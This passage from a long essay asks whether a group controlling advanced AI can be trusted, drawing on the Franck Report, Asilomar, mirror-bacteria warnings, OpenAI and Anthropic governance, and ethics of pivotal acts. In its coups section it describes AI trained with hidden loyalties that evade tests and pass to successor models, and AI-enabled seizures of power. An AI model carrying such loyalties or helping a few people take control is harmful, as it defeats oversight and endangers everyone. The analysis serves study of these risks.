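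Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June but could not see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Compton left it with an assistant, along with a covering note in which he objected that it left out, among other things, the lives that using the bomb might save. By then the committee advising Stimson had recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. The committee asked its panel of four scientists (Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence) about a demonstration. They could suggest none that was likely to end the war, and added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political and military problems. The committee kept to its advice. There is no good evidence that Truman saw the report. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

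The Franck committee correctly predicted the arms race. It expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in four. It is much less clear whether a demonstration would have prevented the race, since Soviet spies were already inside the project.

The seven members of the Franck committee did not speak for all their colleagues either. When the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists in July, 46% chose a "military demonstration in Japan", followed by another chance to surrender before full use of the weapon. About 37% preferred a demonstration away from any battlefield, as the committee did. Only 15% wanted to use the bomb however the military thought most effective. Szilard then collected about 70 signatures on a petition to Truman, but officials held it back until the bombs had fallen.

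The scientists had the most influence before they built the weapon. Franck had used his to obtain a promise that somebody would listen, but not that anyone would follow his advice. Secrecy rules also prevented the committee from appealing to Congress or voters, who might have given the government a reason to reply. Employees of an AI company are in a similar position if they have a right to raise concerns with its board but not with a regulator.

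### Asilomar

The biologists who paused their DNA experiments in 1974 publicly asked others to do the same. The previous year, participants at a scientific meeting had sent a public letter to the heads of the national academies, asking them to study the hazards and consider guidelines. Paul Berg's committee then published its call for a pause in two leading journals. Every laboratory could see what the others had read, and the people asking were giving up experiments of their own. Joliot-Curie had neither of these reassurances in 1939.

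The pause lasted until the conference at Asilomar in February 1975. After three days, participants broadly agreed to use stricter laboratory precautions for experiments they judged riskier, and to keep deferring some kinds of work. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines. The biologists' rules had been voluntary, but now a scientist who broke them could lose a grant. Companies that took no NIH money did not have to comply, though most said they would. Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone but passed none.

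Over the next few years, experiments suggested that the risks were smaller than people had feared, and the NIH relaxed the rules. No known disaster has resulted from the research. This does not show that the pause prevented one because, as Berg later acknowledged, there were no concrete data showing whether the experiments were dangerous or safe.

Critics object mostly to what the scientists left out. Sundaram reports that the few journalists at Asilomar were under an effective embargo, and asks whether the scientists were trying to forestall stricter regulation by others. The historian Charles Weiner complained that they defined the issue as a technical problem that needed "a technical fix", and excluded the purposes of the research and its possible abuse. The narrow agenda probably helped the meeting succeed, because it is easier to agree on laboratory precautions than on whether people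 should alter human genes. But the participants had chosen the question they were best placed to answer, and many of them stood to gain from a favourable answer.

A test of whether outsiders could have contributed came in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a review board of local residents. Its members included a nun who worked as a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research continue with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required, and the city made this law. The residents were not ignorant or hysterical, as some scientists had feared they would be.

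### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists from several countries warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Nobody can make such an organism yet. The scientists argued that it could do exceptional harm to people and other living things, and that nobody should create one without strong evidence that it would be safe. They also asked funders to make clear that they would not support such work.

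Some of the 38 were warning against their own plans. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, the article's first author, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. George Church, another signatory, had written enthusiastically about mirror life in *Regenesis*, his book with Ed Regis. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that they had hoped it could provide a system for industry and experiments that would not interact with other life.

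Like Berg's committee, the group had no power to forbid anything, but it published its reasons and invited criticism. Its members set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to continue the discussion. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium in Tokyo where Japanese researchers considered how to regulate the field. In a video message, the fund's deputy director told them that somebody might be able to create mirror life within 10 to 30 years.

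Official bodies responded fairly quickly. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* lists what several of them did in 2025:

- **Britain.** The government's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting on the risks in January.
- **United States.** The research service of Congress published a briefing the same month, which discussed earlier calls for a moratorium.
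- **Germany.** The central commission for biological safety endorsed the scientists' recommendations in September.
- **UNESCO.** The bioethics committee of this UN agency mentioned the risks in a report.

Scientists and policy specialists also met in Paris and Manchester, and at a workshop on international governance held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. This is a good record for a danger that may be decades away, but it consists of advice and meetings, none of which makes it illegal to create mirror bacteria.

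The hardest decision will be when, if ever, to lift the restriction. According to the notes of the British meeting, "we won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". If so, it may be impossible to produce the evidence that the 38 scientists ask for without taking the risk they warn against. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by former members of an American biosecurity advisory board, draws on earlier disputes about dangerous research with viruses. Those disputes were partly about values, so informed and well-meaning people often failed to agree. The former advisers would first ask whether an experiment addresses a problem that humanity needs to solve to protect itself from a significant threat. Biologists can say whether mirror bacteria would help with such a problem, but they have no special claim to decide how much risk everyone else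 should bear for it.

### What each group needed from outside

| Case | What the group tried to do | What it needed from others | Whether it got this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Withhold its own results | The same restraint from every capable laboratory | No, because Paris refused |
| Fission, 1940 | Withhold its own results | Cooperation from journal editors and American physicists | Yes |
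| Atmospheric ignition | Develop the bomb and judge its safety | Money and secrecy from the government | Yes, without asking most of Congress |
| Franck Report | Change how the government used the bomb | A hearing from people who had not yet decided | No |
| Asilomar | Pause, then set safety rules | Compliance from colleagues and enforcement by a funder | Yes, with gaps for private companies |
| Mirror bacteria | Keep anyone from creating them | Refusal by funders and governments for decades | Partly, so far |

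Restraining one's own work has the best record of the three kinds of responsibility. It succeeded when a few laboratories did most of the work and each had some reason to believe the others would hold back too. That reason was the war in 1940 and open publication in 1974. It also helped that the scientists gave up fairly little. Berg's colleagues lost a few months, and nobody has had to give up a working mirror bacterium. An AI company considering a pause is closer to Joliot-Curie's position, because its rivals may not stop and it could lose a great deal if they don't.

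Custody has a more mixed record. The custodians of the atomic bomb judged correctly that it would not ignite the atmosphere, and they kept their secret from Germany, though not from the Soviet Union. But they depended on a government for money and protection, and the government decided what to do with the bomb. The scientists who objected had already given it the weapon they were worried about. A company that needs investors, chips and state protection to build powerful AI may have as little say over how others use it.

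None of the five groups stopped other people's work by force, so we can learn very little from these cases about pivotal acts. The United States came closest to having the opportunity between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. It proposed international control through the Baruch Plan, and when the plan failed, it did not attack the Soviet project. Defenders and critics of pivotal acts therefore have no past attempt to cite, whether successful or disastrous.

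A success rate calculated from these cases would be misleading. The cases are not independent, because three come from the same wartime effort, Szilard, Fermi, Teller and Compton each appear in more than one, and the biologists in 2024 could learn from Asilomar. The count is also arbitrary, since Szilard's campaign is one failure, one success or one of each, depending on when we say it ended. People remember these cases because the stakes were high or somebody left good records. Researchers who quietly drop a dangerous idea, or who consider asking colleagues to stop but decide it would be hopeless, usually leave no record.

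## Whether a powerful group can be held to its purpose

The physicists who built the atomic bomb needed a government, and the government decided what to do with the bomb. A group that controlled superintelligence might not need anyone else, and outsiders would have to hope that it kept the aims it started with. Soares is fairly confident that a competent group would. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a stronger guarantee, so each wrote a mission into its legal structure and gave some people the power to enforce it.

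### Taking power without many helpers

Even a dictator needs soldiers who will shoot and officials who will pass on orders. In August 1991 a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They point to three risk factors:

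- **AI loyal to leaders.** A head of state could insist that the AI systems running the army and the civil service obey him personally.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone inside a developer could train a model to serve him in secret while it behaves normally in tests. If the model later helps to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have sole use of AI that is better than any human at strategy, hacking or weapons design, and their opponents would have nothing to match it.

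Davidson and colleagues describe a takeover in which a small group controls a superhuman AI, and the AI seizes power for the group. Solving alignment would not prevent this, though it would prevent the more familiar scenario in which an AI with its own goals seizes power for itself. The paper mostly discusses the seizure of a single country, but it suggests that anyone who wanted the whole world might do best to start with the country that leads in AI.

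This is awkward for anyone who favours a pivotal act. The group would need an AI that followed its orders and that nobody else could match, so it would have two of the three risk factors as soon as it succeeded. If it had also worked in secret, outsiders could not rule out the third.

The proposed safeguards are fairly ordinary. Developers would train models to refuse to help with coups, have outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and stop insiders from tampering with them. They would also share their best systems with several independent bodies. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no one person directed too much of it.

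The main weakness of these safeguards is that the people who have to adopt them are often the people they would restrain. But a sincere leader loses little by adopting most of them. A company head with no plans to seize power has no reason to object when auditors look for hidden loyalties, so outsiders could treat a refusal as some evidence of such plans.

### How much weight the 23% can bear

Forethought, the research group behind the report on coups, published Torges's estimate on 26 November 2026. The 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and someone solves alignment. If the chance of both is 40%, the overall risk is about 9%, assuming that so few people could not gain control any other way. This lower figure is not reassuring, because the other 60% includes the cases in which nobody controls the AI.

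Torges built the figure up from separate guesses about each route. This lets a critic see which guess to dispute, but it adds no evidence, since nobody has ever taken over the world with AI and there is no record from which to calculate a rate. The guesses could also all be wrong in the same direction. The limit of 25 people is narrow too, as it would exclude a ruling party of 5,000 that took permanent control, though most people would be no freer under it.

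The ranking of the routes is more reliable than the total. The two largest are an alliance between a democratic leader and an AI company, and an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. A head of government already has an army and police and needs AI mainly to replace the people who might refuse an illegal order, while a company's leader would have to acquire force from nothing. An autocrat has usually also removed most of the domestic opposition.

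Routes that involve only a company's leader still add up to about 8%. That is far more risk than regulators would tolerate from a nuclear power station, and a careful custodian can't dismiss it just because presidents are more dangerous.

### OpenAI's board uses its power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it needed more money in 2019, it set up a company that could take investment and capped investors' returns. It left the nonprofit's board in charge, with a duty to the mission. The company warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

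On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave few details. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor and its supplier of computing, offered to hire them. Altman returned after five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm later reviewed the episode and concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

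It's hard to say whether the directors were right, because they never published a full case. Perhaps the employees corrected a bad decision. But the directors had the legal power that the structure was meant to give them, and they could not use it against employees who were free to take the company's knowledge elsewhere. The employees also had money at stake, since they had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

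In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which its nonprofit would no longer control the business. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued to stop the conversion, but in March 2025 a federal judge declined to block it before a trial. State attorneys general oversee charities in America, and those of California and Delaware looked into the plan. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control.

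The two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business, slightly less than Microsoft's share, and appoints the company's directors. Under conditions the officials won, the directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and a committee of the Foundation can stop a release.

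These are real powers, but most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise. If they disagreed with Altman, they would face the same staff, who now have more money at stake than in 2023. The two attorneys general, unlike the old board, made a decision that employees could not undo by threatening to resign.

### Anthropic's trustees, founders and staff

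Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, designed a different arrangement. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

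A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. According to Ifeng's article *Anthropic*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, the chair is Neil Shah, a global health specialist. The other trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat is empty, and the trustees choose who fills it.

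Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Herbst (2026), in *Fourteen to One*, puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that the company created five classes of stock and put only one on sale.

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on | Share in profits |
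|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

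The headline of Vonk's *Anthropic goes public* (2026) is that "you can buy a share, not a say". Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders even if they all agree. This answers a common worry about the listing, that new owners would force the company to put profit first. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for the stock. Investors paid $83 a share, above the range Anthropic had first proposed.

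But the arrangement protects the mission from investors by giving more power to the founders. They elect three directors and the Trust elects four, so the Trust formally elects the majority. However, if the Trust wants to fill one particular seat of its four, or to remove the person in it without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and refer the decision to an employee vote. With the committee and the employees on their side, the founders could leave the Trust free to choose only three of the seven directors, the same number they elect themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus similarly. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the Trust taking over only once enough of them have left.

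So the employees could settle a dispute between the founders and the Trust. Herbst cites a chart by Steven Rattner, a former adviser to President Obama, which valued the stakes of about 5,300 founders and employees at $433 billion at the end of the first day's trading, including $163 billion for the founders. The rest averages about $51 million each, though the early employees have far more than the recent ones. If the Trust replaced a director to halt a profitable model, it would be asking these people to vote against much of their own wealth. Many might do it, since a lot of them joined because they were worried about AI, but OpenAI's staff had also joined a company with a mission.

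Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support this view, although a former central banker may be better than an alignment researcher at telling a powerful executive to stop. The Trust has had no public test like the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023, so outsiders don't know how it would act.

The listing strengthened one legal check. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its interests, but they need to own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of Anthropic would cost about $30 billion, but now anyone with $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price, can sue. Courts will still defer to any informed and disinterested decision by the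 directors that a sensible person could have made. And people who think Anthropic is gambling with their lives can't sue on these grounds unless they own that much stock.

### A model that should refuse its maker

Anthropic has also put a safeguard in the technology. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company tries to train into its models. The constitution lists a world takeover by a group of people using AI among the worst possible outcomes, and includes Anthropic and its employees among those who might attempt it.

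The reasoning in Anthropic's constitution for Claude is close to that of Davidson and colleagues. People who seized power in the past needed many others to help them, and AI could replace those others. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such an attempt needs, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if Anthropic asks. One of the constitution's few absolute rules forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the economy or military force. In less extreme cases, Claude should ask whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check that power, and whether they are acting openly.

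A model's refusal would work faster than any other safeguard in this section, because it would take effect at once in every copy, while a board meets every few weeks. It would also be useful against a single rogue executive, who might be able to give Claude orders but not retrain it.

Claude's constitution is a much weaker safeguard against Anthropic as a whole. The company writes the constitution and can revise it. It covers the main models Anthropic offers to the public, but Anthropic says some specialised models do not fully fit it. Most importantly, under the constitution, Claude should also not resist correction. If Anthropic's own leadership engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping, but it should not deceive them, sabotage their work or try to prevent them from retraining it. There are good reasons for this, because a model that fought its developers whenever it judged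 them illegitimate would be very dangerous if its judgement were bad. But it means that leaders whom Claude refused could train a version that agreed.

Independent auditors could make the refusal harder to remove by testing every model that Anthropic used internally, including the specialised ones, to check that each still refused. They would need access that the company could not withdraw when it disliked the results.

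### Whether power changes people

The most famous evidence that power corrupts is poor. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students who played guards mistreated students who played prisoners, supposedly because of the role alone. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier reported from the archives that the experimenters had coached the guards in how to behave. In 2010 psychologists reported, from a sample of 42 people, that standing in a powerful pose for two minutes changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. In 2015 a second team tested 200 people and found that the pose made them feel more powerful but did not change their hormones or behaviour. Many other studies asked people to remember a time when they had been in charge, which is quite different from being in charge.

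In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave some participants control over a real pot of money. These leaders could take more for themselves by leaving the group with less overall. They did this more often when they had more followers or more freedom to choose the payouts. Leaders who scored well on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not keep them from taking more as the game went on.

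DeCelles and colleagues found almost the opposite in 2012. In their studies, a sense of power was associated with more selfish behaviour among people who did not see being moral as central to who they were, and with less among people who did. Both papers date from before psychologists routinely preregistered their studies (committed to an analysis before seeing the data), so neither should count for much. If DeCelles is right, a group of sincere idealists might be safer than most, though Bendahan's findings imply that this advantage would be temporary.

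Research on actual officials is more reliable, and most of it is about accountability. Brazil chose towns by lottery and audited their accounts. Using the results, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in 2011 that mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27% less money than mayors in their last permitted term. In 2018 they and Eric Avis reported that corruption was 8% lower in towns that had already been audited, apparently because officials feared prosecution. Mayors are very different from directors of an AI company, but the finding doesn't depend on how anyone feels about power. Similar people behaved better when somebody could remove or prosecute them, and a group with a decisive lead in AI would face neither threat.

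A group can also lose its purpose without anyone becoming corrupt. OpenAI limited its investors' returns and then dropped the limit. It promised to step aside for a safer rival, and that promise is missing from its new principles. OpenAI had an argument each time, and some were reasonable, since it did need more money than donors would give. Someone who had trusted OpenAI in 2019 because of those commitments would have little left to rely on, even though no single change looks like a betrayal.

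Anthropic's record is more mixed. Mowshowitz complained that its prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down what it would give up for safety, and treats slowing down mostly as something the whole industry should do together. The following month Anthropic delayed its next training run and adopted a waiting period on its own, which was slightly more than a close reader of the prospectus would have expected.

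### What might restrain such a group anyway

Perhaps formal safeguards matter less than who joins. Anthropic's founders made some sacrifice in leaving OpenAI because they wanted to be more careful, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the share price on the first day of trading, that would be about $130 billion. People who mainly wanted to be rich would not have made that pledge. The pledge is weaker evidence that they do not want influence, since whoever decides where $130 billion goes has a great deal of it. Selecting people for their motives also cannot guarantee good judgement, and people who all joined for the same reason may all make the same mistake.

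Staff who disagree can speak out or leave. Butterick (2026) notes in *Big AI to humanity* that in September 2026 workers at an AI company publicly posted gloomy messages about AI ending human life. Such protests sometimes work. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to promise never to criticise it, and the company gave up the practice within days. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a project analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, then dropped that promise in 2025. Employees' influence depends on how much the company needs them, and a company whose models write most of its code needs each employee less.

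Rival companies are a stronger restraint for now. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* observes that no company earns even 1% of the world's income. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of each other in AI capability last June. If one tried to dominate the others, they could resist with nearly equal AI.

Cotra doubts that this balance would survive if AI greatly accelerated AI research. Suppose one company automates its research three months before its rivals and then works ten times faster. By the time its rivals automate theirs, it will have made two and a half years of progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as an attempt to reach this kind of self-improvement, because Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Armies, police forces and auditors would also come to need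 AI to protect people from other AI, so the leading company's customers might be unable to do without the company.

The remaining check is the state. In 2026 the American government placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, and then lifted them. *Fable and Mythos are back* (Kahn, 2026) criticises the government for having no transparent rules for the next release. If the government can restrict the exports of one of the world's most valuable companies, it can surely stop that company's chief executive from taking over the country.

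But officials can use the same power for other ends. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages military contractors from dealing with it. People can disagree about whether a company should set terms for an elected government, but the government was punishing a developer for keeping restrictions of roughly the kind that would make an AI-enabled coup harder.

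Officials with wide discretion over AI companies can therefore restrain them or recruit them, and Torges considers recruitment one of the two largest routes to rule by a few. Congress could reduce that danger by specifying in law when the executive may restrict a model and what it may not demand in return, so that a company under pressure could ask a court to enforce those limits.

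## Acting for people who have not agreed

Even a group that kept to its purpose and obeyed every law could endanger people who had never agreed to the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal as the bridge begins to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, and they say no. Häggström thinks that developers who release ever more capable AI are taking a much larger gamble with eight billion people without asking them.

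A group that wants to prevent a catastrophe would instead compare itself to a taxi driver whose brakes have failed as he rolls towards the canal, and who thinks trying to jump it is the best chance of saving anyone. Philosophers have well-developed views about whether he may do this without asking his passengers, but they worked out most of those views for cases involving trolleys, vaccines and road traffic, where the numbers are smaller and better known.

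### The duty to rescue

Someone who can save a drowning child by getting wet has a duty to do so. Peter Singer used this case in 1972 to argue that people in rich countries should give far more to famine relief, and even philosophers who reject that conclusion mostly accept the duty to save the child. The duty applies when somebody is in real danger and someone else can help without too great a sacrifice. It might well require an AI company to publish a safety method that it would rather keep for itself.

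The need to save people is a much weaker justification when the rescue harms someone else. Philippa Foot imagined someone driving to save five people from a rising tide. A man lies trapped on the only road, and the driver can reach the five only by running him over. Most people agree with Foot that the driver must stop.

A group planning a pivotal act could reply that Foot's trapped man gains nothing from the rescue, whereas the group is trying to save everyone it endangers. That reply is good if the only danger is extinction, but poor if the group's attack on rival data centres also brings down a power grid and kills hospital patients, because those patients would lose their lives while everyone else became safer.

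### Lesser evils and necessity

People may sometimes harm one person to save several. In the standard example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains that the workman keeps his right not to be killed under this lesser-evil justification. The good therefore has to be substantially greater than the harm, and most people think someone owes compensation. Some philosophers think the workman may fight back. If they are right, a country may resist a group that sabotages its AI projects, even if the group was justified in acting. The group would have to count a possible war among the risks of its plan.

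Attackers lose their right not to be harmed by the force needed to stop them. Some philosophers think this is true only of blameworthy attackers, which might exempt a developer who sincerely believes that its model is safe. Others think people can lose this right just by knowingly doing something risky, so a developer building a system that could kill everyone would have little ground for complaint if someone destroyed its chips. The eight billion bystanders keep all their rights on either view.

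The group could also be the attacker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a homeowner who takes aim at an innocent stranger, whom she mistakes for his identical twin, an escaped murderer. Her mistake is reasonable, but many philosophers think the stranger may kill her to save himself. A laboratory whose system was in fact safe would be in the stranger's position if the group acted against it.

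International law has a stricter test for states. Under Article 25 of the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state can plead necessity only if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. A state that contributed to the situation cannot plead necessity.

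In 1989 Hungary abandoned a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia, partly because it feared for its drinking water. It argued that it had acted out of necessity, but the International Court of Justice rejected that defence in *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). The judges accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain enough. However, they found Hungary's fears too uncertain, thought it had other ways to deal with them, and held that it had helped to create the situation. They also ruled that a state is not the sole judge of whether it acted out of necessity.

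Article 25 does not cover private companies, but its conditions are a reasonable test for anyone:

- **Imminence.** A catastrophe five years away could qualify if it were nearly certain, or if the last chance to prevent it came much sooner. With AI, near-certainty is exactly what informed people dispute.
- **Last resort.** The plan fails this condition while laws, treaties and public warnings still have a fair chance of working.
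- **Proportion.** The act has to make the people it endangers much safer overall, including from any retaliation.
- **Clean hands.** This excludes most AI developers.

*Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes the defence of necessity as covering a state that breaches an obligation owed to "a less imperilled State". This fits extinction awkwardly, since every state is in the same peril. The state that acts cannot claim to have more at stake than the others, and they have as much reason as it does to want a say in the remedy.

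### Consent that people would have given

A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim without consent because the patient cannot answer, waiting is dangerous, the operation is for the patient's own good, and the surgeon has no reason to expect a refusal. Defenders of a drastic act could argue that nearly everyone would likewise agree to a plan that made them safer.

Unlike someone who is unconscious, the world's eight billion people can be asked for their views. A group could at least describe the kind of act it had in mind to a random sample of them and ask whether they would agree to it, without revealing when or how it would act. If it expects people to refuse, it cannot rely on their hypothetical agreement.

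It is also hard to know what they would agree to. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that nobody has shown that people who weigh risks differently would settle on the same rule. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, similarly objects that people with a different attitude to risk could reasonably reject a fixed limit on acceptable risk. Someone might understandably prefer a 20% risk that governments are still working on to a 10% risk managed by strangers, even though that may be a bad choice.

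The philosopher David Estlund has suggested that refusals do not always count, an idea he calls *normative consent*. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help the injured. It would be wrong for the passenger to refuse, so Estlund thinks the passenger has to obey just as if he had agreed. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that normative consent cannot establish political authority. The idea would be dangerous if a self-appointed group relied on it, because the group could decide that every objection to its plan was wrong and therefore void.

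Requiring everyone's actual consent would be too strict, because, as Hansson notes, any resident could then stop everyone else from driving in town. Häggström agrees that the medical idea of informed consent does not suit projects that affect whole societies. He asks instead for democratic consent, given by well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. No country has held such an election, and even if one did, its voters could not consent for the rest of the world.

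### Putting other people at risk

Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates someone's rights. There seems to be no principled cut-off, and forbidding any chance of harm at all would rule out driving a car.

Risk analysts usually judge whether a risk is acceptable by adding up the benefits and the risks. Hansson thinks this ignores who bears the risks. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Venting would kill ten people on average, while sending in the repairman would kill fewer than one. Hansson still thinks a rational manager could refuse to send him in. Minimising expected deaths works well for something like seat belts, because the outcomes average out over thousands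 of accidents, but that reason doesn't apply to a single event that kills everyone.

Hansson starts instead from a right not to be put at risk by others. He holds that other considerations can override this right only when the person exposed belongs to an equitable system of sharing risks and herself gains from it. Driving qualifies because the people I endanger are also allowed to drive near me.

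A pivotal act could benefit everyone, but it seems hard to fit into an equitable system. The group would gain the same added safety as everyone else, plus control of the most powerful technology in the world. It also couldn't let others do the same to it, since the purpose of the act would be to stop them.

Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon, think an act is right only if no individual could reasonably reject the principle behind it. They disagree about whether to judge people's complaints by the risks they face beforehand (*ex ante*) or by what happens to them (*ex post*). Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the difference with a case from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death,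 so about 1,000 will die.

If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child beforehand and the safe one 8, so everyone should want the risky one. But a contractualist who judges by outcomes picks the safe vaccine, because children who die under the risky one have a far stronger complaint than children left with a paralysed leg by the safe one.

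Rüger thinks outcomes should matter more. In his main example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either shoot at the one weak box, killing the hostage inside, or shoot at the 25 strong ones, disfiguring the people in them. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, a contractualist should spare that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has slightly better prospects when the villain shoots at the weak box (about 9.62 out of 10, against 9.52), so Frick's view would allow killing whoever is in it. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make that difference, and he seems right.

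Both views face difficulties. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) observes that judging by outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, while judging by prospects can reduce to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the *ex ante* view cannot explain why the victims of a permitted risk should get compensation. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that happen and the risks people have to live with. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* would still judge beforehand, but by the objective risk rather than by what people know, which might help with the opaque boxes.

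The dispute matters a great deal for smaller disasters, such as a blackout that affects hospital patients, but less for extinction. Some of the vaccinated children die so that others can walk normally, whereas nobody survives an extinction to benefit from it.

### Knowing best and being in charge

Joseph Raz thought an authority is legitimate when people who follow its orders do better at what they already have reason to do than they would by using their own judgement. This is the most promising theory for a small group of experts. Every AI developer already has reason not to kill everyone, and each might gladly slow down if the others did. A body that understood the danger and could coordinate them would do them a service.

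A secret group would not have authority in Raz's sense. His theory concerns orders that people can follow, and sabotage gives them nothing to follow. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that, under Raz's view, people need not understand an authority's reasoning but must be able to judge its record. Nobody has a record of preventing AI catastrophes, and a group that averted one might have no way to prove it.

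Estlund objects that knowing the right answer does not give anyone the right to rule. When the economist Bryan Caplan argued that economists should have more power because they know more about policy, Estlund replied in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Reasonable citizens could doubt that a particular set of experts is as wise or impartial as it looks, and Estlund thought this was enough to defeat the experts' claim to rule.

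In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund says the question of what makes someone boss sometimes has a satisfactory answer, but "because I know best" is not one. Caplan replies in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that it is at least better than "because there are more of us". Estlund's test requires a claim to expertise to be generally acceptable, leaving aside people who are crazy or vicious, and Caplan suspects that this comes close to assuming that democracy is right.

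Caplan has found a real weakness, since the conclusion depends on whose objections count. But this is a bigger problem for a group acting alone, which would have to decide for itself which of its critics were unreasonable. Estlund's objection also applies more strongly to a group that plans to enforce a ban on powerful AI for decades than to a single emergency act, which needs no authority over anyone.

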